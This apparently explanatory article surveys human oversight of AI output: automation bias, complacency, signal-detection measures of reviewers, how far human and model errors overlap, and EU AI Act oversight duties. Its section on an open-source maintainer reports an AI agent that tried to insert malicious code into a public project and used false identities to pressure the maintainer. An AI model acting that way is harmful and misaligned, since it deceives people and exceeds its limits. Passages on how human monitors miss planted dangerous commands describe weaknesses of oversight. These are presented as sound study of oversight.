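# Human-AI team cognition in oversight: how reviewers' judgments depend on the AI and on one another

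## What reviewing AI output involves and how it is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly takes the form of review. An AI system produces a diagnosis, a mark for an essay, a shortlist of job applicants or a command to run on a computer, and a person, the reviewer, can accept, change or reject that output before it takes effect. Reviewers have usually seen the AI's answer before forming their own judgment, have some impression of how often the AI is right, and may know what their colleagues think. Research on team cognition examines how this information affects the reviewer's decision. Team cognition is the knowledge and communication through which several people and machines reach a judgment together.

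Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation, where pilots were checking automated advice decades before language models existed. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put flight crews through a simulated engine shutdown and compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of pilots followed the wrong advice, while 25% made the same mistake with the traditional checklist. Since a quarter of the pilots erred without automated advice, the automation accounts for only 50 of the 75 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues concluded that making the procedure more automatic, whether by computerizing it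 or by having crews work from memory, discourages crews from gathering information.

### Who sees what, and in what order

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram and a program suggests a classification. The radiologist may see the suggestion from the start or only after recording a reading. Psychologists have long studied the second order in what they call the judge–advisor design. Usually, a "judge", who alone has the final say, makes an estimate, receives another from an "advisor", and then gives a final answer. The advisor used to be another person but is now often a program.

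In other systems, the AI decides and a person may veto. For example, an autopilot holds the altitude unless the pilot steps in. The reviewer sees the decision as it takes effect or shortly before, and doing nothing counts as consent, so the reviewer must first notice that something needs judging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes this "on-the-loop monitoring" from "in-the-loop" checkpoints, where nothing happens until a person approves.

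AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages, have made common a third arrangement, in which the agent stops and asks permission. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around such agents, the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision, and resumes according to the answer. Designers choose which actions trigger a request. On the scientific computing platform that *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes, an agent may freely edit files inside the user's project folders, but it needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. Submitting a workflow to run always requires approval.

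A reviewer who approves an agent's actions sees one proposed action at a time and may see very little of where it leads. Approving actions differs from checking the finished work, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends that teams treat the two as separate checks. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents had done. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and looking over the result, and they shifted between these methods depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and the time they had.

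A person can oversee an agent without answering every request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three arrangements for the same simulated day of an assistant's work. In the first, the user approved or denied every action. In the second, a model judged each action and passed only some of them to the user. In the third, the user wrote standing rules before the agent began, and so judged kinds of action before seeing any particular one. The volume of actions creates pressure to use the second or third arrangement. The Singapore Consensus holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them, and recommends relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable.

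Several people may also review the same output. They can work in parallel without seeing each other's verdicts, work in sequence so that the second reviewer sees both the AI's answer and the first reviewer's verdict, or discuss the case together. Reviewers who work in parallel do not influence one another, but they may still lean the same way because they have all read the same AI suggestion. For oversight purposes, a judgment is independent if it is no more likely to be wrong when another judge, human or AI, is wrong.

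### Terms that studies often confuse

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* (1998) defines automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning of it, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in altitude because no alarm sounded. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite other evidence, as when the pilots shut down the healthy engine.

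*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, counted how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students worked through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The students with the aid still made more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 against 83.68, because it helped them on the 88 events where it worked.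 By subtraction, they made about eleven more correct responses than the other students on those events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. If the aid had failed often enough, they would have done worse overall.

Automation bias can occur only when contrary evidence is available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction that nothing in the cockpit contradicts has made a mistake but has not shown bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude operators whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the evidence, from a strong form, in which people are aware of it and follow the machine anyway. The operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War seem to fit the strong form. They had seen that some of the system's displays were wrong but still acted on its threat classifications,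 and the system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The strong form is a case of deference, which means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it. Deference is neither good nor bad in itself, since the answer may be right and the reviewer may have sound reasons for trusting it. Complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. A reviewer who stopped opening the source documents months ago is complacent even if the AI has made no mistake since. Anchoring is the pull of a value or verdict seen first on a later judgment, and it can occur without trust or neglect. Someone can examine all the evidence, think poorly of the AI, and still end up closer to its figure than if they had never seen it.

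The outcome is called over-reliance when a reviewer accepts a wrong answer from the AI, and under-reliance when the reviewer rejects a right one. Psychologists have documented under-reliance as "algorithm aversion", the tendency to discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the person. Calibrated reliance lies between these two failures and means relying on the AI more where it is more often right. Reviewers can base their reliance only on the AI's apparent reliability, meaning how accurate it seems to them. The students in Skitka's study put their aid's record of announcing events at about 81%, when it was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so people can over-rely on a machine without overrating it.

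Suppose an AI tool reports no fracture on an X-ray, but a second view of the same bone shows one. One radiologist does not open the second view because the tool has been right for weeks (complacency). Another opens it and sees the break, but signs the tool's report on the assumption that the tool is more likely to be right (deference). A third studies both views carefully but, having already read "no fracture", mistakes the faint line for a shadow (anchoring). The hospital's records would show the same missed fracture in each case, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Displaying the second view automatically, for example, would help the radiologist who never opened it but not the one who deferred to the tool.

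The literature does not consistently distinguish automation bias from complacency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" for excessive reliance on AI systems in general. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a long-running dispute over causes. One account attributes automation bias to saving mental effort. The other attributes it to trusting the machine more than it deserves, which would make bias and complacency two products of the same overtrust. It is therefore useful to check whether experimenters who report automation bias recorded what people looked at or only what they decided.

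### Measuring the pull of advice

Where the output is a number, researchers commonly use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A teacher gives an essay 60 marks out of 100, learns that the AI gave it 80, and changes the mark to 70. The teacher has moved 10 marks across a 20-mark gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the teacher had ignored the AI and 1 if the teacher had adopted its mark.

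The measure doesn't depend on who was right. If a panel of experienced examiners would have given the essay 65, the teacher was five marks too low before the advice and five too high after it, so the change made the mark no more accurate. If the panel would have given 80, the teacher should have accepted the advised mark in full. An experimenter also needs the correct answer to tell whether advice improved a judgment or only influenced it.

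The weight-of-advice formula also requires a first estimate, so it depends on the judge–advisor order, in which people make an estimate before they see the advice. This order affects the result because people tend to anchor on a figure they have committed to, and in experiments with human advisors they commonly give advice less weight than it deserves. In many workplaces, the reviewer sees the AI's answer immediately and never forms a separate estimate. A low weight of advice in the laboratory does not guarantee that the AI's answer has little influence in those workplaces. To study that situation, experimenters have to compare people who see the AI's answer with people who do not.

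### Measuring acceptance and rejection

In much review, the reviewer either accepts or rejects each output. The two basic measures of such review are the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects, and the rate of false objections, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The following invented figures describe one reviewer who checked 1,000 outputs, of which 50 were wrong.

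| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output wrong (50)** | 40 errors caught | 10 errors missed (over-reliance) |
| **AI output right (950)** | 95 false objections (under-reliance) | 855 correct acceptances |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the rate of false objections is 95 out of 950, or 10%. To fill in such a table, someone other than the reviewer must determine which outputs were wrong, which can be the hardest part of a study. The permission-policy experiment needed separate judgments of whether the assigned task required an action and whether the participant wanted the assistant to take that kind of action unasked, because an action may meet one condition but not the other.

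Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, separates two things that the table mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells good output from bad. (Doctors use the same word for the catch rate alone.) The criterion is how much evidence the judge needs before objecting. If z stands for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

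sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-objection rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-objection rate)]

For the reviewer above, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a sensitivity of 2.12 and a criterion of 0.22. A criterion above zero means the reviewer leans towards accepting. Suppose a manager complains about delays and the reviewer begins to object only when fairly sure. If the reviewer's ability to tell good output from bad is unchanged, sensitivity stays at 2.12, and a catch rate of 50% goes with a false-objection rate of about 1.7%. The criterion rises to 1.06, and the reviewer catches 25 errors instead of 40 and makes 16 false objections instead of 95.

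Over the same change, the share of outputs the reviewer accepts rises from 86.5% to 95.9%. An organisation that tracked only this agreement rate would see a smoother process and would not see that missed errors had risen from 10 to 25. In an extreme case, the rate gives no information about the quality of review. If an AI errs on 30 of 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and accepts 97%. Someone who rejects 30 outputs at random, without reading any, also accepts 97% but catches about one error on average.

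That figure happens to match one from practice. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so careful users might also approve nearly all of them. But Anthropic had reasons to doubt that users were being careful. Its engineers had already described "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and according to the post on the new default, users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. That contrast is only suggestive, because plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands.

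Planting known errors gives a more direct answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the result to justify handing most approvals to the classifier. The published comparison omits how often these testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had stopped expecting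 to object.

There are four main views of human review, which differ on what results to expect and how to respond to them. The first is that a person adds an independent check, so the person and the AI together miss fewer errors than either would alone, as long as their error correlation (the degree to which they are wrong on the same cases) stays low. The second, more pessimistic view is that people stop checking an AI once it looks reliable, so the share of errors they catch collapses just when the remaining errors have become rare and hard to spot. The third is that a reviewer who is wrong more often than the AI will usually do better to defer to it, so a low rate of objection may be a sign of good judgment. The fourth comes from researchers on team cognition, who would judge the people and machines by the verdict they reach together and doubt that the individual reviewer is the right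 thing to measure.

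## The case for human review as an independent second check

Supporters of human review argue that people and AI systems make mistakes for different reasons, so a person will easily spot some errors that the AI would repeat every time it rechecked its own work. Even a reviewer who errs twice as often as the AI can remove many of its errors, provided the two err on different cases.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes how doctors and language models make different errors. Doctors who are burned out or exhausted report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Fatigue does not affect language models, but they invent references, which even a tired doctor is unlikely to do. They also change their answers when the same clinical facts appear in a different order, and go along with unsafe premises in a question.

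A person can also check some of these errors easily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions without internet access. Only about half of the legal norms they cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong norm or did not exist. The answers usually seemed to address the question, but a lawyer can look up a cited statute and find that it does not exist. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that, in reviews of scientific papers, AI systems listed concrete errors while people supplied most of the higher-level criticism.

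### What a second reviewer removes

Suppose 100 of an AI system's outputs are wrong. A reviewer who misses 30% of the errors lets 30 through. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, and the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second lets through 30% of those 30, so only 9 errors pass both.

The second reviewer also adds false objections. If each reviewer rejects 10% of the 900 correct outputs, and either can block an output, one reviewer blocks 90 correct outputs and two independent reviewers block 171.

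Reviewers' misses are often related, because some errors are harder to see than others. Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses and r the correlation between their misses. Then

probability that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

To derive the formula, we score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus m². The correlation is that covariance divided by m(1 − m), the variance of each score. Rearranging gives the formula.

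With m = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, so 19.5 of the 100 errors pass on average. Each increase of 0.1 in the correlation lets another 2.1 errors through. At r = 1, both reviewers miss the same 30 errors, so the second catches none that the first missed.

The same reasoning applies to the AI and a single reviewer, except that their error rates usually differ. If the AI is wrong on a share a of cases and the person, working alone, on a share b, then

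probability that both are wrong = ab + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

The error rates of an AI and a human reviewer only loosely limit how often both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a study of AI systems that check one another, gives the limits. Two judges cannot both be wrong more often than the better judge is, and they are both wrong at least as often as the product of their error rates, unless each tends to be right where the other is wrong. If the AI errs on 10% of cases and the person on 30%, both are wrong on between 3% and 10% of cases. The person could be right on anywhere from none to 70 of every 100 cases the AI gets wrong. Researchers have to give people and models the same cases to find out where in that range the person falls.

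### How far human and model errors overlap

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and gave four AI models the same task. The images resembled those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food. People's pattern of right and wrong answers across the images had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 with each model's pattern. The models' patterns had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, although the models came from three different developers.

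One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and one model's explanation cited the natural-looking textures and lighting. A participant identified it as synthetic, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

Adding more models did little to replace human judgment. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, about four times the share that independent models with the same average catch rate would all have missed. On 18.8% of images, people were right and most of the models were wrong, while on another 15.2% both groups were wrong. People were therefore right on slightly more than half of the images that most of the models got wrong.

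Some of this difference comes from the models' high threshold for calling an image synthetic. None of them called a real photograph synthetic, and on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic ones. When Tan and colleagues used the models' answers and stated confidence to rank the images by how suspicious they looked, the rankings from three of the four models were better than people's. A developer could probably remove some of the models' errors by lowering their threshold, without adding a human reviewer.

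The people caught errors, but they also rejected 35.8% of the real photographs. A coin toss has an error correlation of zero with every AI system, and it would catch half of the AI's errors while rejecting half of its correct outputs. Low correlation is therefore valuable only if the reviewer can also tell good output from bad.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to AI oversight, including spotting unsafe plans and lies by models. For each of 3,957 questions, they took the most common answer among three online workers as the human verdict. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

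The human verdict was right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%, though nobody knows that in practice. Always taking the human verdict would have corrected Sonnet on that 12.7% but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5%.

Shi and colleagues also tried to choose between the two answers automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with the narrower task of fact-checking. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better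 than relying on either alone. People and models do make different errors, but so far researchers have used that difference to improve verdicts only on some tasks.

Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, because an almost perfect AI leaves little for a person to correct. A correlation that looks low in a study of such error-prone models could still mean that reviewers catch few of a reliable model's errors, because the same correlation means less help from people when the AI is usually right. In the earlier example, where the AI errs on 10% of cases and the person on 30%, a correlation of 0.3 means that both are wrong on about 7.1% of cases. The person would then be right on only 29 of every 100 AI errors, compared with 70 if the errors were unrelated.

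Trained experts' errors also overlap only partly with those of AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis 51% of the time across all cases, and 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, when a model had left it off its own list. Groups that combined physicians and models still outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and more accurate successors would leave fewer missed diagnoses for physicians to catch.

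An organisation could also use a different AI model as the second check, which would usually be cheaper. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by different models found 85 of 150 known errors, while two reviews by the same model found 64. In tests by Shi and colleagues, however, adding the human verdict had more potential to improve accuracy than adding a second model. On held-out questions, always picking the correct verdict when at least one was correct would have given 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy for a model paired with the human verdict, against 74.9% for the two models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also cites earlier findings that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, a second model will become a weaker check, which will strengthen the case for human review.

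### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

In these comparisons, people worked without seeing the AI's answer. The low correlations show that people have knowledge the models lack. But most reviewers at work read a confident, well-written answer first, and the correlations don't show whether people still use their own knowledge after doing so.

In one version of AI help, Shi and colleagues showed some workers up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong in a separate test, the human verdict was correct 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, because the assisted workers did better where Sonnet was right. They could not show that they had assigned workers to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from the workers themselves.

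The AI's judgment can also depend on the human's. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after a clinician. In a later analysis of 58 cases from that trial, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A hospital that uses AI to check its doctors may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects if the model can see the doctor's conclusion.

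### An open-source maintainer's refusal

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise. It had given them internet access and had some of their safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where human maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

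The case fits the argument for human review well. The maintainer was not part of the exercise, and AISI had no real-time monitoring that could have blocked the change. The false identities also threatened independence by making one agent's opinion look like that of several people.

We can't estimate a catch rate from a single refusal, however, and successful attempts of this kind are less likely to come to light. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Anthropic's paid testers, who were also reviewing an agent's actions, refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The maintainer may have had an advantage over them, because people who accept code from strangers have reason to expect some of it to be bad.

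### Human oversight in EU law

European law gives human review a similar role. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements.

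The article also identifies automation bias as one way this can fail. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty will be hard to enforce and falls too heavily on providers. Both the design of a system and the setting in which people use it contribute to automation bias, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, largely controls the setting. Awareness is also a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong answer.

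For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 goes further and requires a second reviewer. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so either person can block a false match. If each misses 30% of false matches, 9% would get past both if their misses were unrelated, and 19.5% would at a correlation of 0.5. Separate verification should help to keep the correlation down, but both people are still checking a match that the same system proposed. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

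As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including remote biometric identification. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

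A more general duty to promote AI literacy does apply, but the same regulation weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

The main objection to this view is that people and machines may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Software engineers once hoped that independently written versions of a program would not fail together. Amoei and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown that this should be expected whenever some inputs are harder than others.

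Their point also applies to reviewers. Suppose that half of an AI's 100 errors are easy to spot, so that each reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. The average miss rate is still 30%. Even if two reviewers never influence each other, together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, for a total of 13 errors, compared with 9 in the simple calculation. The correlation between their misses is about 0.19, entirely because of differences in difficulty between the errors.

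In breast cancer screening, too, lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. A model may even learn human mistakes directly, because people with the same habits of thought wrote much of the medical text it trains on.

Amoei and colleagues accept the objection but reply that each hospital can measure the overlap. Before adopting a model, a hospital would record clinicians' diagnoses made without the model's help, run the model on the same cases, and count how often one or both were wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.71%, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as expected. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model when this ratio exceeds 1.2.

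That threshold seems too strict as a test of whether review is worthwhile. The clinicians in the example are right on 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 90.5% if their errors were unrelated to the model's, and many hospitals would be glad of such a check. The threshold also requires a lot of data. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The share of the model's errors that clinicians get right would be easier to interpret, and a hospital could set a stricter standard for cases where mistakes do the most harm.

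Amoei and colleagues also propose that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's, and that disagreements go to an uninvolved clinician. They recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first audit can measure only which of the clinicians' errors the model could correct. Hospitals would then keep checking samples of real cases, since clinicians may learn to defer to the model over time.

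## The case that reviewers stop checking an AI that looks reliable

A hospital that audits its clinicians before adopting a model is testing them before they have got used to it. Pessimists about human review expect the same clinicians to do worse later because the model is good. After months of correct answers, the clinicians expect fewer errors. Checking takes effort, so they do less of it and spend the time on other work. The skills they no longer use decline, and they miss the rare errors the AI does make.

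### The ironies of automation

Much of this argument is more than forty years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where designers automated whatever they could because they thought human operators were unreliable. This left operators with the tasks that designers could not automate, which usually included watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

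Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time.

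When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should decide what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task", and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

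In her paper, Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's experiments, and one of her anecdotes counts against the claim that people stop checking automation that looks reliable. At one automated plant, the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. Still, human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

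Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging each proposed action, keeping track of a long plan and anticipating what might go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current agent designs make this worse.

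### When checking stops being worth the effort

A reviewer does not have to be lazy or biased to stop checking. Suppose that checking an output costs 1 unit of effort, an error that escapes costs 50, and a check finds 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong on a share q of its outputs, then

average saving from a check = 0.8 × q × 50 = 40q

Checking is worthwhile only if 40q is greater than 1, meaning the error rate q is above 2.5%. The table compares an AI whose error rate is above that threshold with a better one whose rate is just below it.

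| AI's error rate | Does the reviewer check? | Catch rate | Errors that escape per 1,000 outputs | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 80% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2.4% | No | 0% | 24 | 1.2 |

The second AI makes about a quarter as many errors, yet slightly more errors escape. Checking its outputs would have let about 5 errors through instead of 24, but the reviewer was still right not to check, because the average loss with checking would have been 1.24 per output, slightly more than without it. A collapse in the catch rate therefore doesn't prove bad judgment. Fewer errors escape if the AI improves further, and an unchecked AI with an error rate of 1% lets only 10 through.

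In the model, the reviewer bears the full cost of an escaped error, which is often untrue at work. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of that cost, checking seems worthwhile only above an error rate of 25%. The reviewer then stops checking even the AI that is wrong 10% of the time. A hundred errors per 1,000 outputs escape, and the organisation's cost per output is 5 units instead of 2. The same happens if the reviewer bears the full cost but believes that this AI is wrong only 1% of the time.

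The model also assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If a better AI makes subtler mistakes, so that a check finds only 40% of them, the threshold doubles to 5%.

Real reviewers can also check briefly or at length. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice by assuming that the chance of finding an existing error rises quickly at first and then levels off:

chance of finding the error within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

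Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. If an error costs R minutes to repair and c minutes if it escapes, the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking no longer saves a minute later. That point comes when the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error has fallen to

κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so this chance is about 0.85%. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the AI errs 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it errs 2% of the time. Either way, errors escape in about 0.85% of drafts. With flexible checking, a better AI saves the reviewer time but does not reduce escaped errors until its error rate drops below 0.85%. At that point, the reviewer should stop checking.

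Misjudging the AI's accuracy changes this result. If the AI errs often enough that even a trusting reviewer does some checking, a reviewer who thinks it ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The loss is only about 7 minutes when the reviewer thinks the AI is ten times less accurate than it is.

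Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine financial figures each. When told that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it missed errors in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It also tended to check either every figure or none, as in the simpler model. But the instructions stated the costs of checking and of errors, which human reviewers rarely know, so the experiment cannot establish how people behave.

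Reviewers can learn an AI's error rate only by checking its work. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Fifty correct drafts in a row rule out only rates above about 6%, so a reviewer who relaxes at that point is guessing that the rate is lower.

### Competition for attention

Checking takes time that a reviewer could spend on other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to operate a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

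In one experiment, participants monitored an automated routine that detected malfunctions while they also did other tasks. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

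People could evidently see the failures when they looked, so they probably missed more in the busier sessions because they were looking elsewhere. That fits the pessimists' account of attention but counts against the stronger claim that people cannot monitor a reliable machine at all. However, the sessions were short, at about the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit for sustained attention. The results also only partly fit the effort model. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, and a reviewer who weighed effort against benefit would have watched those closely. Predictable performance may encourage complacency even when it is not especially good.

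Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. These findings are discouraging for workplaces where reviewers have many other duties.

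*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. That is low for trained people, but complacency is only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to compare physicians who had used a reliable drafting system with others who had used an unreliable one.

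### Why people miss rare errors

Even reviewers who look at every output may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs without any AI. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

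Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation of the effect, in which people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and also want more evidence before they call something a target. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises while their sensitivity stays about the same.

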